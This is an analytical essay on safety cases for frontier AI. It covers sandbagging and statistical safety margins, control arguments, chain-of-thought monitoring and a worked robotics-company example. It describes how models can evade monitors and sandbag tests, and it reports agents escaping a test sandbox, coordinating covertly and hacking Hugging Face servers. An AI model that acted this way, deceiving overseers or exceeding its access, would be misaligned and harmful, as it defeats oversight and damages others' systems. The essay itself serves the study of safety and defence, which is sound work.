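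More attempts help if the model tries at a steady rate.

| Try rate | Highest plausible ability after 0 successes in 50 | Attempts, all failed, needed to bring the limit below 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.1% | 16 |
| 50% | 14% | 35 |
| 36% | 20% | 50 |
| 10% | 71% | 189 |
| 1% | No limit | 1,917 |
| 0% | No limit | No number is enough |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero on eight of the eleven awareness tests, so it would have to be able to pass at least six of those eight to reach the threshold of nine. If its try rate was 50 per cent, the zeros are good evidence that it could not, but at a try rate of 10 per cent they don't settle whether it could.

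An easy way to widen the margin is to count a test as passed if even one attempt succeeds. Google DeepMind does this in its cyber tests, which allow between 10 and 200 attempts at each problem. A model that can solve a problem half the time when it tries, but tries in only one attempt in ten, would have an observed success rate of 5 per cent and fail an awareness test with a pass mark of 20 per cent. But it would have a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, so it would probably pass under the one-success rule. No model in the original study would have passed more than four awareness tests under that rule, so Phuong and colleagues would have reached the same conclusion using it.

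Even this rule works only if the model makes some effort. At a try rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts falls to about 22 per cent. The calculations also assume that the model's effort on each attempt is independent of its effort on the others, which is wrong for a model that holds back every time. A safety margin can therefore compensate for partial effort if the developer can justify a minimum try rate, but no fixed margin is enough when the try rate is near zero.

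### Finding out how hard the model tried

Phuong and colleagues used only prompts to bring out the models' abilities. They wrote the prompts for Gemini and reused them for other companies' models, so they had less confidence in the results for those models. When OpenAI's o1 refused to take part in one of the stealth tests, they left its result blank. They were right to, because scoring the refusal as zero would have made the model look less able.

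Most failures are harder to interpret, but the transcripts can help. In one stealth test, the model acts as an assistant and must make its user miss a meeting without leaving evidence. Most models found and read the email about the meeting, and some deleted it, but none sent a fake reply or cleaned the log. A model that gets partway and then misses a difficult step seems to be trying, although a sandbagging model could produce the same pattern.

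The researchers also gave some models a hint about the configuration settings, and those models passed the awareness tests far more often. Phuong and colleagues concluded that the models had failed because they lacked awareness, not because they could not act on it. This partly answers the reviewers' objection that the tests measure agency, since the models could change the settings once they knew about them. But a well-behaved model may have left the settings alone until it took the hint as permission.

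Falling scores also need an explanation. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than the Gemini 2.5 models on a stealth test that involves working out which emails a monitor reads, although it was stronger in many other areas. It may have been worse at this task, or it may have tried less often. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind judged this very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model lacked the necessary stealth and awareness. The company was therefore using low scores to discount evidence of deception, but a tendency to deceive is a reason to check whether those scores reflect the model's real ability.

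The best way to raise the try rate is to train the model on the test task. The developer either shows it examples of successful attempts or rewards it for succeeding, and then runs the test again.

Training can also help establish a lower limit on the earlier try rate. Suppose a model scores 6 per cent before training and 60 per cent afterwards. If it now always tries, its ability is 60 per cent. Unless training made it worse at the task, its earlier ability was no higher than that, so it tried in at least 10 per cent of attempts. The true figure could be higher, because training may also have taught it something new. This ambiguity is not a serious problem for a safety case, because it leads the developer to overestimate the danger.

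If a model still scores 6 per cent after training, this is good evidence of inability only if the training would have worked on a capable but reluctant model. To train with examples, the developer needs someone who can already do the task well, which is a problem if the task requires better stealth than most people have. When training uses rewards, the model learns only from its own attempts, and Schulz warns that it could deliberately avoid the actions that training would reinforce, which researchers call exploration hacking. He wrote in October 2025 that there were proposals for preventing both exploration hacking and sandbagging, but that nobody had validated them empirically.

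More recent evidence is mixed. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that further training overcame three of four earlier kinds of test model built to withhold answers, but only partly overcame a new kind. A developer therefore can't assume that fine-tuning will bring out everything a model can do. However, these models withheld findings during security work, so the results don't show how often an ordinary model would sandbag on a test of dangerous abilities.

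A developer can test its training on a model that has learned to hold back a known ability, and measure how much of the ability returns. If 80 per cent returns, the developer has some basis for assuming that a suspect model's try rate is 80 per cent after the same training. With no successes in 50 attempts, the upper limit on the suspect model's ability would then be about 9 per cent. This limit depends on the suspect model holding back in much the same way as the test model, which is hard to establish when its motives are unknown.

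### What this repair costs

To rely on a margin, a developer needs evidence for each part of the calculation:

- a threat model that connects a test score to actual harm
- a serious attempt to bring out the model's full ability, including fine-tuning
- an estimate of how much later tools and the next version could add
- a minimum try rate, with evidence that it applies to this model and this test

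Most of this work has to be repeated for each major release. Sixteen tests with 50 attempts each come to 800 runs per model, or about 3,000 if the developer allows for a try rate of 10 per cent, as in the table above. Expensive models may get fewer attempts even when they need more. For Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Phuong and colleagues report a score of zero on one stealth test, with an upper limit of 28 per cent. The Wilson method gives that limit for about ten attempts.

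Collecting human baselines adds to the work. The test of influencing decisions needed more than 200 sessions with human participants, and the baselines for three of the other stealth tests still had only five to seven people each.

Outsiders can check some of this because the original tests are open source. Anyone with access to a model can run them, count the passes and see whether a different pass mark would change the answer. But because the tests are public, later models may have been trained on text about them, which makes the tests easier for those models to recognise.

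The assumptions about effort and growth are much harder for outsiders to check, because they usually cannot fine-tune a company's best model without restrictions and don't know what the company's next model will be able to do. The published results may also be incomplete. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger thezvi complained that Google had run its safety tests on the model but published only a quick summary. Without the total number of awareness tests the model passed, nobody outside the company can tell whether the remaining margin is one test or six.

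A wide margin also restricts models that would have been safe. In the example at the start of this section, a developer who assumes a try rate of 10 per cent has to restrict a model that scores 3.5 per cent. If the model was trying every time, its real ability is a tenth of what the developer could have accepted, and the developer would be restricting it only for lack of proof that it tried.

This is especially awkward for situational awareness, which is useful in ordinary work. In one of the tests, the agent has to notice that somebody has disabled its database tool and switch it back on. A company that uses a coding agent may want it to do that, with permission. The wider the margin, the more often the developer will have to restrict agents for abilities that make them useful.

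A developer may still be able to deploy a model after the safety margin runs out. Google DeepMind's current framework allows the company to deploy a model that has reached the tracked level for stealth and awareness if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, or if the company judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. In either case, the company would no longer be relying on the model's inability.

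## Replacing the inability argument with a control argument

A developer who cannot show that a model tried its best in a test can stop relying on its effort and switch to a control argument. Splitting the risk in two makes the change clearer:

risk = P(model attempts harm) × P(attempt succeeds)

A trustworthiness argument requires the first factor, the chance that the model attempts harm, to be close to zero. An inability argument requires this of the second factor, the chance that an attempt succeeds, even without safeguards. A control argument sets the first factor to 1 and relies on safeguards to keep the second small. The developer no longer has to measure the model's tendency, so it matters much less whether a model failed a stealth test for lack of ability or lack of tendency.

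Setting the first factor to 1 doesn't mean imagining a model that attacks at every opportunity, because such a model would be easy to catch. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding and a 50 per cent chance of getting the model caught and shut down. If the model keeps trying until one or the other happens, its chance of succeeding first is:

0.1 / (0.1 + 50) ≈ 0.2%

A more patient model might attack only when its chance of getting caught is 1 per cent, which raises its chance of eventual success to about 9 per cent. The developer therefore has to assume that the model will attack when it is least likely to be caught.

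### The claims a control argument needs

The developer now has to defend four claims:

- **Adversary model.** The developer has stated how capable an attacker the safeguards must withstand, including what it knows about them and whether copies of the model can cooperate, and the real model is no stronger than that.
- **Coverage.** Every route to the harm runs into a safeguard, wherever the model operates. That includes training and testing.
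- **Effectiveness.** The safeguards stop an attacker of the stated strength.
- **Response.** Once a monitor raises an alarm, someone or something stops the model before it can do the harm.

The last claim is about time:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time the model needs to cause the harm

Dassanayake and colleagues describe how a developer could gather evidence for such claims when a model might manipulate the company's employees. For example, the model might manipulate them into helping it copy its weights (the numbers that make up the model) to an outside server. The developer specifies the safeguards and builds a test version of the workplace. A red team then fine-tunes a substitute model to attempt manipulation while it works on ordinary tasks, such as debugging code. People or smaller AI models stand in for the employees. The testers record how often the model succeeds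 and how long the monitors take to notice, and use the results to estimate the risk in real use.

That estimate is safe only if the test was at least as hard on the safeguards as real use will be. For example, the stand-ins must be at least as easy to manipulate as the most susceptible employee. Volunteers who know what the study is about may be more guarded than that employee, and researchers may be unable to test blackmail or bribery on people.

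Testing also cannot establish very low probabilities. Dassanayake and colleagues give one in a million per year as an example of an acceptable risk that a model will copy out its own weights. If the red team fails in all of 1,000 attempts, the Wilson method used earlier puts the upper limit on its success rate at about 0.4 per cent. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take nearly 4 million failed attempts, and would be enough only if the model made just one attempt a year.

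Three safeguards that each stop 99 per cent of attacks would together let through one attack in a million if they failed independently. But one flaw in shared software can defeat several safeguards at once. To reach the target, a developer could also argue that the model will rarely attempt the harm, but that would bring tendency back into the case.

### How strong an attacker to assume

Ability returns as a premise too. The test results carry over to the real model only if:

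strength of the testers' attacks ≥ strength of the model's attacks

The right-hand side is what the model can do when it tries, which the developer could not measure. Dassanayake and colleagues expect this condition to become difficult to justify once models are comparable to human experts. Until then, a developer can reasonably hire people who are better than the model at the relevant kind of attack, but afterwards it may be impossible to find anyone who clearly is.

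A developer can give the red team advantages that the model should not have, such as details of the safeguards or private information about the people it is trying to manipulate. The size of the advantage needed still depends on how capable the model is. Suppose a model succeeds at 10 per cent of stealth tasks and, to be safe, the developer recruits a red team that succeeds at 30 per cent. If the model was trying only one time in five, its success rate when it tries is 50 per cent, and the red team is too weak.

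The original problem returns only in part. The developer needs only an upper limit on the model's strength, not an accurate measurement, and can make the red team as strong as possible without looking at the model's scores. Some safeguards also depend less on the attacker's skill than others. For example, a model with no access to a system has to do more than persuade a tired reviewer before it can damage that system.

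Another option is to use the model itself as the attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the company told Astra to sabotage its work and hide what it was doing. The attacker then has the right knowledge and skills, but the test again depends on how hard it tries. In one test, OpenAI asked models to solve maths problems secretly while doing a coding job. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, almost completely failed some problems that it usually solves when they are the main task. It may have been unable to do both jobs at once, or it may not have tried hard at the secret one.

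OpenAI also concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly if the model tried. A red team should therefore include attackers whose effort doesn't depend on the model under test, such as people or other models trained to attack.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several models broke out of the environment that was supposed to isolate them while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one.

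OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had tested and validated the isolated environment. The models escaped by using previously unknown flaws. A control argument that relied on this containment would have had a false premise despite the testing.

The adversary was also stronger than the set-up allowed for. OpenAI meant the agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) to work alone, but they found ways to share discoveries and divide the work. Together they could do far more than any single agent, so a red team that imitated only one would have underestimated the threat.

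OpenAI was also not monitoring these tests, although it was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents. It had left out many of the protections in its public products because it wanted to find out what the models could do. A good test of inability removes the restrictions that might hide a model's ability, so the test itself can be dangerous and may need its own control argument.

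The response was too slow. An internal team had noticed forbidden internet access and communication between agents in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI resumed the tests, and the agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company linked it to Hugging Face a day later.

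OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but it is the company's own judgement about an attack it had already studied. During the investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, and the next incident may look different.

The incident did not test a complete control argument, since OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards. It does support the decision not to rely on predictions of motive, because the agents were mainly trying to cheat on difficult test problems. A safety case that dealt only with scheming could easily have missed that route to harm. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

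OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) has since set a target of 30 minutes between the monitoring system flagging suspicious activity and an alert. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to pause the work. The whole process could take an hour, which would have been fast enough in July, when the agents regained internet access three days before they broke into Hugging Face. It would be too slow for a model that could do serious damage in ten minutes. OpenAI's eventual goal is to shut down severe cases automatically.

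### Monitoring the model's written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text is called a chain of thought, and a monitor (usually another AI model) can read it for signs of a planned attack. Schulz proposes a safety case that combines such monitoring with a narrower inability claim:

1. The model cannot cause the harm without reasoning in writing.
2. If the model reasons in writing about how to cause the harm, the monitor will catch it.

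The usual kind of language model can do only a fixed number of steps of computation before producing each piece of text. To work through a longer problem, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Breaking out of a secure server probably takes many such steps.

The written reasoning may not be a full or honest account of how the model reached its answer. Researchers have found models whose answers depended on considerations they never wrote down. Schulz accepts this because the argument requires only that the model cannot do the *dangerous* reasoning where the monitor can't read it. Any harm the model could cause without readable reasoning requires a separate safety case.

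To check the inability claim, a developer can run the usual tests for dangerous abilities while preventing the model from reasoning in writing. If the model reasons in its answer instead, the test will overestimate what it can do without writing, which is fairly harmless. An underestimate is dangerous, and sandbagging is one possible cause. Another is that a model can sometimes do better when it produces meaningless filler text, which gives it more room to compute. The narrower claim is still a mixed prerequisite, but it should have a wider safety margin as long as the model is much weaker without writing.

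To test the monitoring claim, Schulz recommends giving the model increasing amounts of help to evade the monitor and seeing whether it succeeds. In a control argument, the test should include any help a prompt could contain, since a deployed model might come across published research on evading monitors. A trustworthiness argument can use a weaker test, because the monitor only has to work during testing before release, when the developer decides what the model reads.

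Researchers have shown that models can evade monitors completely after enough training in evasion. The developer therefore also has to argue that the model's ordinary training did not push it toward evasion. Schulz describes a rigorous comparison of the two kinds of training as an open problem.

### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor

Less than a year after Schulz's roadmap, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability had decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card includes results from AISI as well as from OpenAI itself:

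| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning, in human working time (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Share of cases in which the model followed an instruction about how to write its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| The same for medium-length reasoning (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

Astra can solve maths problems more than eight times as long as Sol can without writing anything down, so a safety margin based on Sol might no longer be enough to support the inability claim. But solving maths problems is different from carrying out cyberattacks, and AISI could not complete any tests of Astra working as an agent. AISI also warned that the maths result may overstate Astra's ability if it had seen similar problems in training.

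The other results in the table are relevant to the monitoring claim because a model that can control what it writes may be better at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. In one of OpenAI's tests, a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack when nobody had mentioned monitoring to Astra. When OpenAI told Astra about the monitor, without asking it to hide anything, Astra wrote less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks.

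Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better, catching every attack in that test and missing almost none in a separate test of sabotage. However, OpenAI's production monitoring system sometimes failed to give the sabotage top priority, the level that pages the security team. A low-priority alert may satisfy the effectiveness claim but not the response claim if nobody reads it until the damage is done.

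The results were more reassuring for problems that Astra could not solve without writing. When OpenAI asked it to solve some of these secretly, a monitor with a full view always noticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and suggested that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this conclusion. A notebook would be useful to somebody plotting a revolution even if the secret police were going to read it, because the plotter could write down train times without mentioning the revolution. Similarly, written reasoning could help a model cause harm without revealing the harm.

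This objection is serious because it reveals a gap between the two claims in the case. A model might need to write to carry out an attack, but not need to write anything suspicious. To close the gap, the developer has to show either that the model cannot cause the harm without *incriminating* reasoning, or that monitoring its actions would catch the attack anyway. A test that bans all written reasoning cannot show the first, because it also removes harmless notes.

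OpenAI points out that its findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. Both points are relevant to the actual risk, but they do not repair a control argument, which already assumes that the model will try to evade monitoring. A developer who relies on them is arguing from the model's tendencies again. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats monitoring as a second layer of defence and accepts that it cannot replace good alignment as models become more capable.

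Future designs could make written reasoning even less useful. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about Astra's use of looped transformers, which can run the same internal layers several times before writing anything. The experts it quotes were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody can read a model's reasoning. Schulz's whole approach depends on the leading models continuing to reason in text, or in something people can translate into text.

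### What control costs

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen and attack its research environments and to extend its monitoring. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. It had also found that Astra might have reached the most serious level of hacking ability in its safety policy. The delay therefore reflects more than the time needed to fix one failed safeguard, and it gives an idea of what a developer may have to give up when its models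 become too capable for its controls.

Monitoring is a continuing cost. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the models it monitors, although the figure varies a lot between types of work. If the monitored models accounted for half of the computing power a developer used to run all its models, the overall increase would be about 10 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring.

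OpenAI warns that its safeguards for Astra will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but when a company runs Astra through its own software, the task stops. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce these interruptions but let more attacks through.

### What outsiders can check

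Outsiders can test safeguards more directly than they can test a model's motives, because they can attack a monitor or an isolated environment. One successful attack refutes a claim that the safeguard always works. Failed attacks are weaker evidence, because their value depends on the attackers' skill.

They also need enough access and time. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, produced a 91-page analysis of the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs in May and the alert on 19 July, so the two organisations could say little about how well OpenAI responded.

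AISI had limited time to test Astra and made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall. It found that up to 80 per cent of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. It warned that this could undermine monitoring based on the summaries, which it intends to use in its cyber tests. Other researchers cannot easily repeat AISI's maths test because, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI does not publicly offer a version of Astra with written reasoning turned off.

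The strength of the adversary remains a matter of judgement even with full access, because no experiment can show that a red team has thought of everything a future model might try. A reviewer can at least ask who the attackers were, how long they had and what they knew about the safeguards. The reviewer can also ask them to attack a deliberately weakened version of the safeguards first. If they cannot break that version, their failure to break the real one is very little evidence that it is secure.

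## A worked conversion: a coding agent at a robotics company

A company that builds on another company's model needs its own safety case, and may hope to reuse one the supplier has published. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, an imaginary firm called RobotCorp tries this with Google DeepMind's inability case and ends up with a case that rests mainly on control. In this desk exercise, a team of four with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy played RobotCorp's experts and decision-makers over 12 weeks, with help from two senior colleagues. They gathered no evidence that any of RobotCorp's safeguards work, so the exercise can show what a converted case has to contain but not whether it would succeed.

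### From the supplier's case to a funding decision

RobotCorp makes robots that share a workspace with people, for example in car factories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write robot software faster and more cheaply. The company already has a safety case for human-written code, so the team only has to address the new risks from the agent, which might write harmful code by mistake or by scheming.

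The original plan was to let the whole company use the model. The team studied Google DeepMind's case and the external review of it, and found three obstacles to reusing the case:

- The claim covers use inside Google, where the developer could assume a level of oversight that RobotCorp may not have.
- The reviewers had put severe harm at more than $1 billion, but RobotCorp's limit is $10 million. A model that could do $500 million of damage would satisfy the claim and exceed RobotCorp's limit fifty times over.
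- The case still had open defeaters, some of which the team could not resolve.

The team then narrowed the decision to one coding agent for product development. RobotCorp's safety engineers would not use it, because the team was unsure of the risks of letting an agent help build the systems meant to catch harmful code.

Next, the team listed the routes to harm. The agent could put harmful code into the robots or act on RobotCorp's own systems. For example, it might divert money to pay for unauthorised computing power, alter a contract or tamper with the evidence behind the safety case. To block these routes, the team added safeguards and widened the system under assessment to include the process for checking code, the robots' safety features and the arrangements for withdrawing bad code.

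Even this wider case could not support deployment, because the safeguards had been planned but not built. So the team changed the decision again. The head of product development would decide at a project review whether to fund building the safeguards and gathering the evidence, and RobotCorp would decide about deployment later.

This is a sensible response to missing evidence, since the company can stop a project at any time but cannot undo an injury. However, a funding decision also depends on costs and benefits, and the team had no estimate of what the safeguards would cost, how much faster the engineers would work or how often false alarms would interrupt them. The safety case can't show whether RobotCorp would do better to train its engineers or buy them conventional tools.

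### The risk target

The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The team counts harm over the lifetime of the products, which would include a robot injuring two people five years later because of code from these three months.

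The team divided the target between different causes:

1/10,000 = 1/20,000 (human malice) + 1/40,000 (mistakes) + 1/40,000 (scheming)

Harm without human malice is therefore allotted 1 in 20,000, half of it for scheming. The team developed only the scheming part and left malice and mistakes to separate safety cases.

The sum works only if every scenario belongs to exactly one cause. The team's rule is to assign a mixed scenario to its dominant cause, but the team has not tried this on real examples. Suppose a criminal hides an instruction in a document, and the agent follows it and conceals a flaw in the code. The people writing the scheming case and the people writing the malice case might each leave this scenario to the other group.

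The arithmetic also has a problem. The team allows the full 1 in 40,000 for scheming that causes harm through product code. That leaves nothing for scheming that acts directly on RobotCorp's systems, for which the team set no figure. This would be easy to correct in a draft, but every safeguard for product code would then have to meet a stricter target.

More seriously, the team never derived the figure of 1 in 10,000. One member, playing the decision-maker, recorded that they did not understand the derivation at all and that the decision depended on it. If RobotCorp renewed the claim every three months and only just met it each time, the risk would be about 1 in 2,500 per year. Whether that is acceptable depends on factors such as how many robots the company sells and how many people work near them. The team could start with the method in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming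 Inability Safety Case*, which bases the rigour a case needs on the severity of the harm, people's exposure to it and how controllable the system is.

### Inability, physical limits and code oversight

The team supported the claim about product code in three ways. One is the inherited inability argument that the agent lacks the ability to sabotage the code by scheming.

Another safeguard is a set of physical limits on the robot that software cannot override. The agent also cannot change safety-critical settings, and a separate monitor can respond if the robot behaves abnormally. These measures are meant to work whether the bad code came from scheming or from a mistake.

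The last support is code oversight, which is supposed to catch harmful code before it becomes part of the product:

- Each change must correspond to an approved requirement or request.
- Several automated tools check the code in an environment that the agent cannot alter.
- A further check examines the agent's changes together, in case pieces that look harmless separately become harmful in combination.
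- Two people review any change that affects safety, and they don't see the agent's explanation on their first reading.
- If RobotCorp confirms that the agent is scheming, it suspends the agent and withdraws everything the agent has contributed since the last version known to be clean.

In its adversary model, the team assumes that the agent codes at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, knows the whole review process and can spread an attack over any number of changes. But the agent cannot alter the checking tools or the record that links changes to requirements.

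The team did not say what share of attacks the oversight must catch. A rough calculation gives an idea, leaving the inability argument aside and assuming one attack in the three months:

chance of harm = share of attacks that code oversight misses × share of those that the physical limits fail to stop

If the physical limits stop 99 per cent of the attacks that reach them, code oversight has to catch 99.75 per cent to meet the target of 1 in 40,000. By the Wilson method from earlier, RobotCorp would need to plant about 1,530 test attacks and catch every one. If the physical limits stop 99.9 per cent, code oversight needs to catch only 97.5 per cent, and about 150 test attacks would be enough. The company would also have to prove that the physical limits are that good, and that attacks that get past the code checks are no more likely than others to get past the limits.

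Physical limits also prevent injuries much better than they prevent financial losses. Faulty software could ruin $10 million of a customer's products without making a robot move dangerously. For an attack like that, code oversight might have to meet the target alone. RobotCorp would then need to run about 154,000 test attacks and catch every one, which is hardly realistic.

The team expects to delete the inability argument from any future version. The document describes Google DeepMind's case as flawed and then uses it to build confidence, which the team admits is incoherent. The document also doesn't adequately define stealth or basic situational awareness. If the argument stays, a busy decision-maker could easily count it as a third layer of protection, although it is only an extra support.

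### What happens to the doubts

The team listed 18 defeaters and sorted them by the part of the case that they attack. Eleven concern inability, four concern control and three concern the structure of the case. It is more useful here to sort them by what happens to them once control replaces inability:

| After the conversion | Doubt | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| Gone | Oversight may work less well on AI than on people | 1 |
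| Gone | Harm may not require stealth or awareness, and the terms are unclear | 3 |
| Gone | The tests of stealth and awareness are narrow, noisy or too similar | 4 |
| Still there | The agent may act faster than people can respond | 1 |
| Still there | The agent may use methods that no human would | 2 |
| Still there | Tools, memory and accumulated context may add abilities that the tests missed | 1 |
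| Still there | The model may recognise tests and change its behaviour | 1 |
| New | The different parts of code oversight may fail for the same reason | 1 |
| New | Nobody has an established way to check many changes together for a hidden attack | 1 |
| New | The risk target has no derivation | 1 |
| New | Using the agent may change how employees behave | 1 |
| New | Teams that may not use the agent might do so unnoticed | 1 |

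Deleting the inability argument would formally remove all 11 defeaters against it. But four of them concern what the real agent can do, and RobotCorp still has to know that to decide how strong its safeguards should be.

The team removed the doubt about oversight of people and AI by withdrawing the assumption behind it. Nobody had quantified that assumption, and no measurement could have shown it to be wrong. The team now claims instead that code oversight will catch a specific share of attacks, which it has not yet set, without too many false alarms. This is an improvement because RobotCorp can test the claim and could find it false.

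The team also went through ten doubts about oversight, some of which are in the list of 18. It considers four of them cancelled because RobotCorp no longer relies on a human reviewer outwitting the agent:

- An agent that codes better than the reviewers could slip harmful changes past them.
- It could write more code than they can read.
- It could split an attack between several changes.
- It could sway reviewers with its descriptions of the changes.

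"Cancelled" is too strong for the last of these, because the team warns elsewhere in the safety case that the way the agent describes a change can direct a reviewer's attention even when the reviewer has not seen the agent's full explanation.

Speed is still a problem, but a smaller one. Because code has to pass the checks before it enters the product, a slow reviewer delays the work but doesn't let an attack through. Some attacks will still be discovered only later, perhaps after the robots have shipped. Suspending the agent wouldn't fix those robots, so RobotCorp would have to audit the software and possibly recall them. The team counts any risk that these measures don't remove as residual risk.

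The most serious of the new doubts is that the safeguards could share a weakness. RobotCorp chose several automated tools hoping they would miss different things, but if they all miss the same attack, they are no better than one tool. The agent could cause this by helping to write the tools, so the team doesn't count any tool the agent worked on as an independent check. Tests for the product code are harder to deal with, because the agent writes them as part of its job and RobotCorp uses them as evidence that the code is safe.

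### Does evaluation awareness still matter?

The team rates evaluation awareness as a severe problem for the inability argument but considers it inapplicable to the control arguments. Similarly, it deliberately leaves sandbagging unaddressed in the oversight argument because the checks examine the code the agent actually writes, regardless of its test scores.

That is right about the physical limits. If a robot arm cannot exceed a certain force, the agent's performance on a stealth test makes no difference. It is also right about the daily operation of the code checks, because a scanner can find a flaw in real code whether or not the agent was trying its best last month.

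But RobotCorp also has to show that the checks are good enough, which requires test attacks at least as strong as the agent's own. The team asks AI developers to publish ability test results so that customers can calibrate their adversary models. If an AI model held back in those tests, customers would assume too weak an attacker.

Suppose code oversight catches 99.75 per cent of the test attacks but only 95 per cent of the agent's best attacks, and the physical limits stop 99 per cent of the attacks that oversight misses. One of the agent's best attacks then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing harm. That is 20 times the allowance for scheming and five times the target for all causes together.

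RobotCorp's checks on the agent over time have the same weakness. Whenever the model version, the software around it or its permissions change, the agent can only propose code until it passes a new validation. RobotCorp would also periodically check whether the agent's behaviour still matches its objective. An agent that recognises either kind of check could behave well until the check is over. It might also become more capable without triggering a new validation, as it gets to know the code and the reviewers. The team member who assessed the system description listed this among the things they weren't confident about.

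Evaluation awareness therefore affects the control argument too, though less directly than the inability argument. One precaution is to assume a stronger attacker when the model scores high on ability tests, because it has shown what it can do, but not to assume a weaker one when it scores low. This limits the damage from sandbagging, but it doesn't settle how strong an attacker RobotCorp should assume.

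Another team member worried that the project review could be the first of many similar decisions. If nobody can rule out sandbagging, each round of evidence may be inadequate, and RobotCorp will eventually have to choose between deploying the agent under uncertainty and giving up.

### What customers need from the developer

Other customers face the same difficulty as RobotCorp, because the developer's oversight doesn't come with the model. A true inability case would avoid this problem, and so would an argument that the model is aligned and would not cause harm anywhere, but the team knew of no such alignment case. Each customer therefore has to build its own control argument, even if it knows far less about the model than the developer does.

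Other industries have long dealt with this. A company that sells a component for a car or a railway signalling system often doesn't know exactly how the customer will use it, so it states the conditions under which its safety claims hold, and the customer has to meet them. International standards for cars, railways and industrial electronics all provide for documents that state these conditions.

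*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* recommends the same for frontier models. For a coding agent, one condition might be that it must be unable to alter the tools that check its code. The developer would also describe the known ways the model can fail or be attacked, how reliable it is, and what it can do in ability tests. These results would apply to a particular version and set-up, so that customers know when to reassess the risk.

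If the conditions had been stated, RobotCorp would at least have seen from the start that the original claim depended on Google's oversight. Stating them would also make it clearer who is responsible when something goes wrong. The developer is responsible if the model does something the developer promised it could not do, and the customer is responsible if it gave the agent access to the checking tools despite the condition.

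Conditions that customers must meet are less useful if the developer doesn't know which ones would be sufficient. The maker of a brake sensor can test it over the full range of temperatures it is likely to face, but nobody can list everything a coding agent might do with a company's software. A developer might respond by setting conditions so strict that few customers could meet them. A small firm, for instance, may not have two qualified reviewers for every safety-relevant change. Conditions about versions work only if the developer lets customers keep using the version they tested, or at least warns them before changing it.

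The developer can also see the total risk better than its customers can. If 1,000 companies each accepted RobotCorp's limit and only just met it, there would be, on average, one case of unacceptable harm every two and a half years. Each customer might reasonably consider its own risk small, and none would be responsible for the total.

### Comparison with human insiders

An AI agent with access to a company's systems is in some ways like an employee who might abuse that access, so the team checked its work by comparing RobotCorp's case with the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) guidance on human insiders.

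According to NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning*, a deliberate insider event requires a person with capability, motivation and opportunity. Opportunity means access and a reasonable expectation of success. NPSA advises organisations to address all three, and warns that they affect one another, since a highly motivated person may acquire new skills or create opportunities.

RobotCorp's case addresses capability in the inability argument and the adversary model, and opportunity in the safeguards. It barely addresses motivation because the team assumes that the agent is misaligned. Once the inability argument no longer holds, RobotCorp will be assuming that the agent is both capable and motivated, and almost all of its protection will come from denying the agent an opportunity. That is normal for a control argument, but an employer would find it odd to plan only for hostile, highly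 skilled employees without estimating how many there are.

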